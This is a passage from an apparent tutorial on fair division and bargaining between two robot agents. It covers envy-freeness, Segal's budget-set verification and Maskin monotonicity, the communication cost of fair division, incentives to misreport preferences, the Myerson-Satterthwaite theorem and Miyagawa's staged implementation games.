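If agent 2 cuts instead, it might split the time into day and night. Agent 1 then takes the day, which is worth 24 of its 36 units, and agent 2 keeps half the hours. Both divisions are envy-free, but the agent that chooses does better than the agent that cuts. Agent 2 could also cut the time into two identical parts, each with 6 day hours and 6 night hours. This would be envy-free but wasteful, because agent 1 would gain from swapping its night hours for agent 2's day hours, and agent 2 would lose nothing.

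In the earlier example of the shared computer hour, agent 1 has a half-hour job and agent 2 can use the whole hour. The only envy-free split is 30 minutes each, which is also the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky split of 20 and 40 minutes would leave agent 1 wanting agent 2's share.

### The envy-free plan that agent 1 refuses

The robots divide work rather than goods, so a robot envies the other if it would rather have the other's place in the lottery over roles. Agent 1 expects 6 − 4p units of work and agent 2 expects 2 + 4p. Agent 1 envies agent 2 if p is below 1/2, and agent 2 envies agent 1 if p is above 1/2. Only p = 1/2, where each agent expects 4 units, is envy-free. Both robots can confirm this without knowing what the other's goal is worth.

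But agent 1's goal is worth only 3 to it. At p = 1/2 it loses 1 and agent 2 gains 2, so agent 1 refuses. Every deal that both agents would accept, from p = 3/4 to p = 1, leaves agent 2 envious. Payments would not help, because a unit of work costs both agents the same. With any mixture of work and money, neither envies the other only if they split the total burden of 8 equally, and agent 1's share of 4 would exceed the 3 its goal is worth.

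The robots can avoid the problem if they are willing to give up one of the goals. In the earlier coin toss over whose goal to achieve, each robot has a 50% chance of getting its goal and expects to do 1 unit of work. Neither would gain by swapping chances and workloads with the other, and both would accept the toss.

The refusal at p = 1/2 shows a limit of envy-freeness as a standard for joint work. Equal claims make sense for goods that nobody owns, but here each robot can walk away, and agent 1 has much less to gain from staying. Envy-freeness does not depend on that difference, which is also why the robots can check it easily.

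### The oracle and the budget sets

*The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) studies the general question of what agents have to reveal to show that an outcome meets a standard. Segal represents a standard as a choice rule, which assigns a set of desirable outcomes to every combination of preferences the agents might have.

Segal imagines an oracle that knows both agents' preferences and must prove to an outsider, who knows neither agent's, that outcome x is among those the rule selects. The oracle publishes a message, and each agent accepts or rejects it by looking only at its own preferences. If both accept, this must prove that x is among the selected outcomes.

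No such oracle exists, but imagining one gives a lower bound on how much real agents must communicate. The oracle could publish the whole transcript of any honest conversation in advance, and each agent could check whether it would have said its own part. An honest conversation therefore cannot be shorter than the oracle's shortest proof.

One kind of message consists of the proposed outcome x and a list of alternatives for each agent, called its budget set. An agent accepts if it does not strictly prefer anything in its budget set to x. The name comes from markets, where a shopper facing fixed prices can check that no other affordable basket is better. The two agents' budget sets can differ, and choosing them well is what makes the proof work:

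- To prove that a division is envy-free, the oracle gives each agent one alternative, the same division with the shares swapped.
- To prove that no alternative is better for both agents, it puts every feasible alternative in at least one of the two budget sets. If both agents accept, then for each alternative there is an agent that does not prefer it to x.
- To prove that a deal is in the core, it also puts what each agent could get alone in that agent's budget set.

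At p = 7/8, for example, the oracle can give agent 1 all the lower values of p, agent 2 all the higher values, and both the option of no deal. Both agents accept, which proves that the deal is efficient among those that achieve both goals and that neither agent would prefer no deal. But the same kind of message works for every p from 3/4 to 1, so it does not show that 7/8 is fairer than the other values in that range.

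Budget sets can verify a rule only if it is Maskin monotonic, a condition that comes from the economist Eric Maskin. Suppose a rule selects x, and the agents' preferences then change, but each agent ranks above x only alternatives that it already ranked above x. The rule is Maskin monotonic if it still selects x after every such change.

Segal's theorem is that budget sets can verify every outcome a rule selects exactly when the rule is Maskin monotonic. The proof is short:

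1. A larger budget set gives stronger evidence, because an agent that accepts it has compared x with more alternatives.
2. The largest budget set that an agent would accept contains everything it ranks no higher than x. If a proof with these largest sets fails, every proof with budget sets fails.
3. When both agents accept the largest sets, the outsider learns only that x stands at least as high against every alternative as it does under the preferences the oracle described. The true preferences could be any that fit this.
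4. The proof therefore succeeds exactly when the rule selects x under all of those preferences, which is what Maskin monotonicity requires.

Segal notes that several earlier authors had stated similar results, and that the theorem leaves open whether some other kind of message could prove an outcome desirable with less information. He shows that this is impossible for rules with a stronger property, intersection monotonicity. For these rules, any message that proves an outcome desirable must reveal enough to construct budget sets that also prove it. The no-envy rule, the core and any combination of them have this property.

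The weak form of the Pareto rule, which requires only that no alternative be better for both agents, also has this property. The strong form, full Pareto efficiency, is not even Maskin monotonic. Suppose agent 1 prefers x to y and agent 2 prefers y to x. If agent 1 becomes indifferent between them, no alternative has moved above x in either agent's ranking, so both agents still accept the same budget sets. But x is no longer efficient, because y is better for agent 2 and no worse for agent 1. The two forms are equivalent if both agents always want more of some divisible good, such as money.

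### Why equal gains fail

The robots' fair deal at p = 7/8 fails Maskin's condition. Suppose agent 1 values its goal at 4 instead of 3, and agent 2's preferences stay the same.

The change raises agent 1's utility from each prospect by the probability that the prospect achieves agent 1's goal. The deal at p = 7/8 is certain to achieve the goal, so its utility rises by 1. No other prospect's utility can rise by more, whether the prospect is another value of p, no deal, or a gamble that might sacrifice the goal. So p = 7/8 does not fall relative to any alternative in agent 1's ranking, and agent 2's ranking has not changed. A Maskin monotonic rule that selected p = 7/8 before the change must therefore still select it.

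The gains are now 4p − 2 for agent 1 and 4 − 4p for agent 2, and both robots would accept any p from 1/2 to 1. All three solutions that singled out 7/8 give a new answer:

- The Nash solution maximises (4p − 2)(4 − 4p), which is largest at p = 3/4.
- The best gain for each robot is 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each a gain of 1, at p = 3/4.
- The egalitarian solution sets 4p − 2 = 4 − 4p, so p = 3/4.

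None of the three is Maskin monotonic, so budget sets cannot verify any of them. For example, if the oracle proposes p = 7/8, both robots accept the same budget sets whether agent 1's worth is 3 or 4, so their comparisons don't reveal which it is. Each robot gains 1/2 if the worth is 3, but if it is 4, agent 1 gains 3/2 while agent 2 still gains 1/2.

A cleverer message would not help much. Write w1 and w2 for the two worths. As long as both robots gain, their gains are equal when

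p = 1/2 + (w2 − w1)/8,

so p = 7/8 gives equal gains only if w2 is exactly 3 more than w1. Suppose agent 1 would accept some message both with a worth of 3 and with a worth of 4. Agent 2 decides from its own preferences, so its answer is the same in both cases. If it accepts, the message "proves" equal gains in two situations, and in one of them the gains are unequal. Any valid proof must therefore pin down agent 1's worth exactly, and by the same argument it must pin down agent 2's.

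Honest agents can provide such a proof. The oracle announces worths of 3 and 6, each robot confirms its own number, and anyone can do the arithmetic. If the agents are honest, full disclosure like this can verify any rule. But agent 2's fair share then depends on a number only agent 1 can confirm, and agent 1 would get a better deal by understating it. With envy-freeness, agent 2 can tell from its own preferences whether it has been treated unfairly.

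The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions also fail Maskin monotonicity for a simpler reason when the agents have no agreed unit of utility. Both solutions depend on the scale of each agent's utilities. Rescaling doesn't change how an agent ranks the outcomes, so a Maskin monotonic rule must ignore it.

Some rules pass Maskin's test on a technicality. Suppose the robots adopt the equal-gains deal with a 1% chance of doing nothing. The chosen lottery then gives some probability to each basic result: agent 1 has the light role, agent 1 has the heavy role, or there is no deal. Segal shows that a rule that selects only such lotteries is automatically Maskin monotonic. If agent 1's worth rises, a deal that is certain to achieve its goal rises in value to it by more than a deal with a 99% chance. The chosen lottery therefore becomes less attractive relative to some alternative, and the condition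 no longer applies. But budget sets that detect so small a change also reveal agent 1's worth, so the robots would give up 1% of their gains and still have to disclose everything.

### The smallest rule that passes

Economists had met the same obstacle while studying Nash implementation. There, the agents know each other's preferences, but an outsider who does not must design a game whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly those a rule selects. Maskin proved that this is possible only for monotonic rules. *Nash implementation with little communication* (Segal, 2010) explains why the two problems are connected. At an equilibrium, each agent only needs to check that it could not get a better outcome by changing its own strategy, and the outcomes it could reach this way form a budget set.

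In 1992 J. Howard argued that the Nash bargaining solution cannot be implemented in this way, because it is not Maskin monotonic. Vartiainen's *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem* (2006) gives an example in which two agents share a cake. At first, each agent's utility is the fraction of the cake it gets, and the Nash solution gives them half each. Agent 2 then becomes averse to risk, so that a fraction a of the cake gives it a utility of √(a/2). It still ranks certain shares as before, and it now prefers half the cake for certain to more gambles than it did. But the Nash solution reduces its share to a third. Every solution that picks a single pair of utilities, and gives an agent less when it becomes more averse to risk, fails in the same way.

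Vartiainen then proves that no efficient, symmetric and single-valued solution is Nash implementable if the agents could have any continuous utility functions that increase with their share. An efficient and symmetric rule that is implementable must therefore allow more than one outcome in some cases. He also finds the smallest such rule, whose outcomes are included in every other one. It selects every efficient outcome that each agent likes at least as much as a fair coin toss for the whole cake.

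In the example, a coin toss for the cake is as good for agent 1 as half the cake for certain. For agent 2, who dislikes risk, it is only as good as a quarter. The rule therefore allows any division that gives agent 2 between a quarter and a half. This range includes the equal split and the Nash solution, which Vartiainen shows the rule always allows. Each agent can compare the proposed division with the coin toss from its own preferences, and budget sets can establish that the division is efficient, but these checks can't narrow the range any further.

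The robots do not have such a convenient coin toss. If the winner always gets the light role, the toss is equivalent to p = 1/2. Agent 2 would then insist on a p of at most 1/2 and agent 1 on at least 1/2, leaving only the envy-free plan that agent 1 refuses. If the winner may only choose among deals that both robots would accept, the toss is equivalent to p = 7/8. But the lowest p that both would accept, 3/4, depends on agent 1's worth, so agent 2 cannot work out what the toss would give it. This problem does not arise with the cake because everyone knows that both agents would rather have any share than nothing.

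Vartiainen's result depends on the wide range of preferences the agents might have. If they can rule some of these out, more solutions may become implementable. In the extreme case where both robots know both worths, they can check p = 7/8 by arithmetic.

*On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules* replies to Howard differently, by defining the choice rule in terms of the bargaining solution itself rather than the outcomes it produces. Such rules satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity, which is enough for Nash implementation. This answers the objection that no game could support the Nash solution. It seems less useful to an agent that has been offered p = 7/8, because the agent still has to establish that the solution gives 7/8 for these two robots.

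### Checking a division, finding one, and proving that none exists

So far, someone has always proposed an outcome for the agents to check. Checking for envy-freeness is easy even when preferences are complicated. If two agents divide m indivisible items, a message of m bits can state who gets each item, and each agent then says whether it envies the other.

Efficiency can be much harder to check. Suppose two agents negotiate a contract with L yes-or-no clauses. Everyone knows that, other things equal, agent 1 prefers yes on each clause and agent 2 prefers no, but the agents may have any preferences about how the clauses combine. Segal's results imply that, in the worst case, a proof that a contract is efficient and acceptable to both takes at least C(L, L/2) − 1 bits, where C(L, L/2) is the number of ways to choose half the clauses. With 20 clauses, the proof takes at least 184,755 bits.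 It is this long because it has to identify, for each rival contract, an agent that does not prefer that contract. The robots don't need such a long proof because their deals lie on a line and everyone knows which direction each robot prefers.

Finding a good outcome can also be harder than checking one, even when the agents know that one exists. In an example from Segal, two managers have to choose two workers who share a language. There are 3m workers, each of whom speaks one language. Of the 2m languages, m have two speakers each and m have one. Only manager 1 knows which language each worker speaks, and only manager 2 knows which 2m + 1 workers manager 2 will accept. Each of the m − 1 other workers rules out at most one of the m pairs, so at least one acceptable pair always remains. With 3,000 workers, an oracle that knew both managers' information could name such a pair in about 24 bits.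 Without an oracle, the number of bits the managers need to exchange grows in proportion to the number of workers.

With indivisible items, a fair division may not exist. If two agents both want a single item, one must go without. Plaut and Roughgarden therefore ask how many bits honest agents must exchange, in the worst case, to find a fair division or show that none exists. They also consider approximate fairness. For a number c between 0 and 1, a division between two agents is c-envy-free if each values its own share at least c times as much as the other's. It is c-proportional if each values its own share at least c/2 times as much as all the items together.

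The answer depends on how the agents value bundles. Valuations are submodular if they have diminishing returns, so that an item adds less to a larger bundle. They are subadditive if two bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values, which includes all submodular valuations. General valuations only require that extra items never make a bundle worse. For two agents and protocols that never err, Plaut and Roughgarden find that the cost is polynomial in the number of items in the following cases and exponential in all others with c above 0:

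| Valuations | c-envy-freeness | c-proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular | c below 1 | c up to 1 |
| Subadditive | c up to 1/2 | c up to 2/3 |
| General | none | none |

All the efficient protocols in the table start with cut-and-choose. If agent 1 can find a split where it would be satisfied with either side, it proposes that split and agent 2 chooses a side. The case where no such split exists is harder, but it also provides some information about agent 1's preferences.

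For 1/2-envy-freeness with subadditive valuations, if agent 1 has no split to offer, it must value one item more than all the others together. Agent 1 names that item. If agent 2 is satisfied with the remaining items, the division is fair when agent 1 takes the named item and agent 2 takes the rest. Otherwise, both agents care most about the same item and no fair division exists.

For exact proportionality with submodular valuations, agent 1 adds the items to a pile one at a time and reports how much each adds to the pile's value. Agent 2 estimates a bundle's value to agent 1 by adding up the figures for its items. Because of diminishing returns, the estimate may be too low but is never too high. This is enough for agent 2 to work out which side of any split would satisfy agent 1. The two sides' estimates add up to agent 1's value for all the items, so at least one side has an estimate of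 half that value or more and must satisfy agent 1. The other side does not, because agent 1 had no split to offer in which both sides would satisfy it. In total, agent 1 sends at most m + 1 values and one bundle.

The result for approximate envy-freeness with submodular valuations is less practical than it looks. Agent 1 lists its minimal bundles, meaning those that satisfy it but would not if any one item were removed. Plaut and Roughgarden prove that there are fewer than 2(m + 1)^(8/(1−c)) of them. This bound is polynomial in m for any fixed c below 1, but at c = 0.9 the exponent is 80. The actual number of minimal bundles may be far smaller.

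Finding out whether an exactly envy-free division exists can take a lot of communication, mainly because it is hard to prove that none does. In the hard cases that Plaut and Roughgarden construct, there are 2k items and an agent is satisfied only if it gets at least k of them. Each agent has a private list of which half it prefers in every even split. If the two lists differ anywhere, a fair division exists, because each agent can take the half it prefers. If the lists are identical, no fair division exists, and the agents have to compare the entire lists to be sure. Each list has 92,378 entries for 20 items, which is trivial for a computer, but about 69 billion for 40 items.

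An oracle could prove that a fair division exists by naming one, but to prove that none exists, it would need a different message for each list the agents might share. Suppose the same message worked both when the agents share list A and when they share list B. Each agent checks the message only against its own list, so agent 1 with list A and agent 2 with list B would also accept it, even though a fair division exists in that case.

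The agents can communicate much less if they tolerate a small chance of error. To test whether their lists match, they pick a random set of entries, code each as 0 or 1, and compare whether their totals are odd or even. If the lists differ, this test detects the difference half the time, so a few repetitions make an error unlikely. Plaut and Roughgarden use this idea to show that exact envy-freeness requires little communication for two agents with any valuations. With randomness, proportionality also requires little communication for subadditive valuations, but not for general ones, where an agent may find neither side of a split acceptable.

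With three or more agents, both standards require exponential communication for every c above 0, even with submodular valuations and randomised protocols. Cut-and-choose no longer works, because if one agent cuts the items into three parts, the other two may want the same part. A proposed division is still easy to check, since each agent only has to compare its own share with the other shares or with the whole.

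The answer can be hard to compute even when the agents need to communicate little. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, each agent can report all its preferences with m numbers, one per item. But even when two agents have identical valuations, deciding whether an envy-free division exists means deciding whether those numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

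When an exact solution is unavailable or impractical, agents can use a weaker standard. A division is envy-free up to one good if any envy would disappear after removing some single item from the other agent's share. If each agent values a share at the sum of its values for the items, the agents can always reach such a division by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item. Walsh reports that the division that maximises the product of the agents' utilities also meets this standard and is Pareto efficient. But from its own preferences, each agent can check only that the division is envy-free up to one good for itself. To confirm that the product is as large as possible, it would also need the other agent's utilities.

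## Misstated preferences and outside options

The checks described so far work only if each agent answers honestly about itself. Under the equal-gains rule, either robot can get a better deal by lying.

### A false worth in the robot example

The rule computes p = 1/2 + (w2 − w1)/8 from the worths that the robots report. If agent 2 truthfully reports 6 and agent 1 reports 3 − d instead of 3, the rule sets

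p = (7 + d)/8.

Agent 1's true gain is then (1 + d)/2 and agent 2's is (1 − d)/2. With d = 1/2, for example, agent 1 gains 3/4 and agent 2 gains 1/4. But the false report makes agent 1's gain look smaller by d, so it appears to be (1 + d)/2 − d = (1 − d)/2, which equals agent 2's gain whatever the value of d.

An auditor checking the reports could recompute p, watch the lottery and count the block operations, and everything would match the contract. Agent 2 can't detect the lie either, because an honest partner with a worth of 2.5 would have left it in the same position. Exposing the lie requires evidence about agent 1's actual worth, such as a disclosure certified by a trusted third party.

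Agent 1 can get the same result by lying about its outside option. Suppose it reports its worth truthfully but claims it can gain t elsewhere if talks fail. Equal gains over this new disagreement point require 4p − 3 − t = 4 − 4p, so p = (7 + t)/8. The rule depends only on the difference between an agent's worth and its outside option, so a false claim about either works equally well.

If agent 1 understates the plan's worth by an amount d greater than 1, the reported worths add up to less than the plan's cost of 8 and there is no deal. If agent 2 also understates its worth, by e, the true gains are (1 + d − e)/2 for agent 1 and (1 − d + e)/2 for agent 2, as long as d + e is at most 1. If the agents know each other's worths, each does best to understate its own by the largest amount that still allows a deal, given the other's lie. At d + e = 1, agent 1 gains d and agent 2 gains e. Any split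 of the surplus is therefore possible, although both agents' gains are always zero according to the reports.

### Lies about goals, worths and risk

Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyse such lies by adding a preliminary round in which both agents declare their private information. The agents then negotiate as if the declarations were true.

They first let agents lie about their goals. In one block puzzle, each agent would need 8 operations to reach its goal alone, and a joint plan achieves both goals in a total of 8. A fair coin toss over the roles saves each agent an expected 4 operations compared with acting alone. Agent 1 instead declares a different goal that it could reach alone in only 4. The agents agree that agent 1 will do 2 operations and agent 2 will do 6, which seems to save each of them 2. But the plan also happens to achieve agent 1's real goal, so agent 1 actually saves 6.

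An agent can gain by lying even when the agents' goals conflict and they can only toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. In another puzzle, agent 1 falsely claims that it would also accept an outcome that takes less work to reach. The lie raises its chance of winning the toss from 1/2 to 4/7 and its expected gain from 2 to 18/7, while agent 2's expected gain falls from 2 to 10/7. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a mechanism that removes the incentive to lie about goals.

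When only the worths are private, they suggest a strategy for declaring them. In situations like our two robots', an agent adds half of the extra work that the joint plan requires to the cost of reaching its goal alone, then declares the result or its true worth, whichever is lower. Each robot could reach its goal alone for 2, and the joint plan costs 4 more than the two separate plans, so the result is 2 + 2 = 4. Agent 1 declares its true worth of 3 and agent 2 declares 4. The total of 7 doesn't cover the plan's cost of 8, so the robots lose a deal that would have benefited both. The strategy is not stable here either, because agent 2 would do better by declaring 5, which leads to p = 3/4 and a gain of 1.

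Zlotkin and Rosenschein also compare two ways of treating agents that both declare worths below the cost of acting alone. A strict mechanism ends the talks, while a tolerant one lets them continue. If cooperation is the only way for either agent to gain, the strict mechanism blocks a worthwhile deal. The tolerant mechanism allows the deal, but each agent can gain by lowering its declaration further. Neither mechanism makes honesty an agent's best strategy, although Zlotkin and Rosenschein think agents may often know too little about each other to exploit the tolerant one.

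Agents can also lie about their attitude to risk. In the cake example from the previous section, the Nash solution gave a risk-averse agent a third of the cake instead of half, so such an agent has a reason to claim that it is indifferent to risk. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gets the same numbers for a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it may keep.

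Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this incentive for a single divisible good. If agents can claim only to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, claiming neutrality is best whatever the other agent says. To see why, let f and g be the reported utility functions, with f(0) = g(0) = 0, and let x be the first agent's share. The Nash solution satisfies

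f′(x)/f(x) = g′(1 − x)/g(1 − x),

so a report that raises the left side at every x gets the first agent a larger share. For a risk-averse report, f′(x)/f(x) is at most 1/x, and a risk-neutral report reaches 1/x everywhere. Both agents therefore claim neutrality and get half the cake each. The solution was meant to respond to their attitudes to risk, but in practice it ignores them.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies the same kind of game with several goods. For a large class of bargaining rules, the equilibria in which both agents report linear utilities lead to much the same allocations as a market in which each agent starts with half of every good. These allocations still depend on the agents' true preferences, so lying does less damage than one might expect. In the robots' case, however, lying can still let one robot take the whole surplus or prevent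 a deal.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer rule might make honesty pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that there are limits to this even in the simplest case, where a seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. They ask for rules that meet four conditions:

- Each trader does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does too.
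- Each trader, knowing its own value, expects at least to break even by taking part.
- No outsider puts money in.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and only then.

By the theorem, no rules meet all four if the traders are risk-neutral, their values are private and independent, and the ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps. Because of the revelation principle, this holds for every form of haggling, not only for rules under which traders report their values. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both traders for their true values, work out what each would have done in the game, and carry out the result. A trader that gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by playing the original game differently, which is impossible in equilibrium.

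The proof is easiest to follow when both values are uniform between 0 and 1. Under the fourth condition, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + ε, could pretend that its value was v and gain ε more than that buyer each time the trade went through. To keep buyers honest, a buyer's expected gain must therefore grow at a rate of v as its value rises, so a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2. That averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need an average of at least 1/3, but the total gain from trade averages only 1/6.

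Myerson and Satterthwaite then find the rules with the largest expected gains. In the uniform case, these rules allow trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If z is the difference in values, the expected gain is the integral of z(1 − z) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible 1/6. Under these rules, 7 in 16 of the worthwhile trades don't happen, but those are the trades with the smallest gains.

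Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple game that achieves this. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value v1 asks for (2/3)v1 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v2 offers (2/3)v2 + 1/12. If the values are 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. A mediator could get honest reports by applying these formulas on the traders' behalf, but the same trades would fail.

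The robots' bargaining problem is the same game. Let x = 2 + 4p be the work agent 2 expects to do. Agent 1 gains x − (8 − w1) and agent 2 gains w2 − x. Agent 1 is therefore like a seller with value 8 − w1, agent 2 is like a buyer with value w2, and x is the price. The equal-gains rule puts x halfway between the two reported values.

Suppose each robot knows only its own worth, with agent 1's drawn uniformly from 2 to 4 and agent 2's from 4 to 6. If their true worths are 3 and 6, the equilibrium reports are about 2.83 and 5.5. The rule then sets p = 5/6, so agent 1 gains 1/3 and agent 2 gains 2/3. If agent 2's worth were 5.4 instead, it would report 5.1. The reports would then add up to less than 8, so the robots would make no deal despite a surplus of 0.4. In general, they make a deal only if their true worths add up to at least 8.5. If the joint plan and no deal are the only options, Myerson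 and Satterthwaite's result implies that no other rule would give them a larger total gain on average.

Most of the theorem's assumptions matter, and some agents may be able to escape them:

- Voluntary participation. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found rules that are honest, efficient and free of subsidies, but under them a trader that knows its value may expect to lose. Such rules could suit two agents that sign before they learn their own values.
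- No outside money. In the uniform case, a subsidy of 1/6 is enough, which is as much as the trade is worth on average. An outsider would need a reason of its own to pay this.
- No gaps in the range of values. Suppose the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 then leads to trade exactly when it is worthwhile. But even a small probability spread over the whole of both ranges brings the impossibility back.
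- Overlapping ranges. If the buyer always values the object more, any fixed price between the two ranges will do.
- Independent values. If the values are correlated, each trader's value is evidence about the other's, and the rules can include bets on the other's report that favour a trader who has been honest. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* credits McAfee and Reny (1992) with showing that the distribution of information matters.
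- Utility that is linear in money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, assume instead that a richer agent would pay more for the object. They find that efficient trade is possible if the agents' utility functions don't depend too strongly on their private information.
- Only two traders. A later version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade becomes nearly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, which is little help to two agents that have only each other.

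The theorem also deals with a single object. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two agents negotiating over two assets, where each agent has three private numbers instead of one.

### Staged games for agents that know each other

The problem is different in Nash implementation, where the agents know each other's preferences but an outsider, such as an arbitrator, does not. Each agent would still lie to the arbitrator, so the arbitrator's best hope is to enforce the rules of a game in which self-interested play leads to the fair outcome.

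The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are not Maskin monotonic, so no game can have them as its only Nash equilibrium outcomes. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) explains that games with several stages can implement many more rules. These games use subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is best from every point in the game onwards, including points the agents never reach. We can find this equilibrium by backward induction, which means solving the last stage first.

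The cake example with a risk-averse agent 2 shows how these games work. Agent 1's utility is its share of the cake and agent 2's is the square root of its share, both on scales from 0 to 1. The Nash solution gives agent 1 two thirds of the cake, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62%, which gives both agents a utility of 0.618.

Moulin (1984) designed a game for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) describe this game as an auction. Each agent bids a probability of breakdown. The lower bidder proposes a division, and the other agent either accepts it or demands the whole cake. If the other agent demands the whole cake, the talks break down with the probability that the proposer bid. Otherwise, that agent gets it all.

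In equilibrium, both agents bid 0.382. A demand for the whole cake is then worth 0.618, so the proposer offers the other agent a utility of 0.618 and also keeps 0.618. A lower bid would let an agent propose, but it would also make the other agent's demand for the whole cake worth more. If agent 1 bid 0.3, for example, it would have to offer agent 2 a utility of 0.7, or 49% of the cake. If agent 1 bid more than 0.382, agent 2 would propose and agent 1 would still get 0.618.

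Howard (1992) did the same for the Nash solution. An older argument by Harsanyi, which Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn build into a staged game, shows why self-interest can lead there. Let agent 1 claim the division x and agent 2 claim y. Agent 1's risk limit is the highest chance of breakdown it would accept to insist on x rather than settle for y, which is 1 − u1(y)/u1(x). Agent 2's is 1 − u2(x)/u2(y). Rearranging the terms shows that agent 1 has the higher limit exactly when

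u1(x)u2(x) > u1(y)u2(y).

In the staged game, the agent with the higher limit can make the other concede. Each agent therefore wants to claim the division with the largest product, which is the Nash solution. For example, if agent 1 claims two thirds of the cake and agent 2 claims half, their limits are 0.25 and 0.18, so agent 2 concedes.

This argument depends on the agents agreeing about how bad a breakdown would be. *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining* (Crawford, 1980) shows that even small differences in their views on this can drastically change the argument's conclusions, depending on how optimistic the agents are. A convincing lie about an outside option would create such a difference.

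Miyagawa (2002), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, gives a single design that works for both solutions and many others. It rescales each agent's utility to 0 at disagreement and 1 at its best outcome. The version for the Nash solution has four stages:

1. Agent 1 announces a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each agent, that add up to at least 1.
2. Agent 2 either repeats the pair or replaces it with a different pair that has the same product. If agent 2 repeats it, agent 2 moves next. Otherwise agent 1 does.
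3. The agent that moves next either quits or stays. If it quits, it names any division and gets it with a probability equal to its own number in the pair from stage 2. Otherwise there is no deal. If it stays, it proposes a division.
4. The other agent accepts the proposal, or it names any division and gets that with a probability equal to its own number. Again, there is otherwise no deal.

An agent that quits or rejects will ask for the whole cake and leave the other agent with nothing, so its number is the utility it can guarantee itself at that point. In equilibrium, agent 1 announces (0.667, 0.577), the utilities under the Nash solution. Agent 2 repeats the pair and proposes two thirds of the cake for agent 1 and one third for itself. Agent 1 accepts because rejecting would give it no more utility.

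If agent 1 is greedy, it might announce (0.9, 0.9), a pair of utilities whose product is larger than any division can achieve. Agent 2 knows that if it changed the pair, agent 1 would quit and take the cake. It therefore repeats the pair and quits first, which gives it the whole cake with probability 0.9 and leaves agent 1 with nothing. If agent 1 is too modest and announces (0.6, 0.55), agent 2 replies with about (0.44, 0.75), which has the same product and is just feasible. Agent 1 then gets only 44% of the cake. Agent 1 does best by announcing a pair with the largest product that some division can achieve.

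To get the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Miyagawa changes only stage 2, where the smaller number in the pair must now stay the same, rather than the product of the two. The agents announce only numbers and divisions, and the arbitrator never needs to learn their preferences.

The design does not cover the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions. These depend on the units of utility, and Maskin and Sjostrom explain that no game could implement such rules. The theorem also assumes that disagreement is the worst outcome for both agents and that each agent's favourite outcome is as bad as disagreement for the other. The robots don't satisfy these assumptions, because agent 2's favourite role would cost agent 1 more than agent 1's goal is worth. The arbitrator would have to exclude such deals, and it can't identify them without knowing that worth.

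Even in the cake example, the game can fail if an agent is wrong about what the other wants or knows. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 is risk-averse, when it is risk-neutral. Agent 1 announces (0.667, 0.577) as before, but given agent 2's real preferences, no division of the cake gives utilities with a product that large. If agent 2 knows about the mistake, its best response is to repeat the pair and quit. Agent 2 then gets the whole cake with a probability of 0.577, and there is a 42% chance that nobody gets any. Agent 1 gets nothing in either case. Every agent except the last to move needs to know more than its own preferences. Agent 1 even has to know that agent 2 knows agent 1's preferences, because agent 2's reply depends on what it expects agent 1 to do next.

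Backward induction can fail even if this knowledge is perfect. In equilibrium, agent 1 is indifferent in stage 4 between accepting and rejecting, and if it rejects, agent 2 gets nothing. Miyagawa admits that if agents break ties in the wrong way, an agent earlier in the game may have no best move. Offering the other agent slightly more would solve this if that agent cared only about its own share. But Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn cite experiments in which people rejected unfair ultimatums even though rejecting left them worse off, so offering slightly more may not be enough.

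The games also depend on wasting the cake in some outcomes, even though both agents would then prefer to divide it. If agent 2 quits and the lottery comes up "no deal", the agents can still share the cake. If they expect to do so, quitting is worth more than the number in the pair, and the reasoning behind the earlier stages no longer holds. Maskin and Sjostrom note that such renegotiation is a particular problem when there are only two agents. To prevent it, either the arbitrator must be able to destroy the cake or the agents must be able to commit in advance to leaving it undivided.

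## Finding out what another agent wants

The staged games work only for agents that already know each other's preferences. An agent's statement of its worth is weak evidence, because it gets a better deal by stating a lower figure. Agent 2 could instead ask agent 1 for proof, watch how agent 1 behaves, or inspect the system that produces that behaviour.

### Proof that an agent can show or withhold

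Suppose a trusted auditor will certify only true statements about agent 1's worth. Agent 1 can still stay silent or have something vague certified, such as "at most 3.5". Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions agent 1 will reveal everything, even when the truth doesn't help it.

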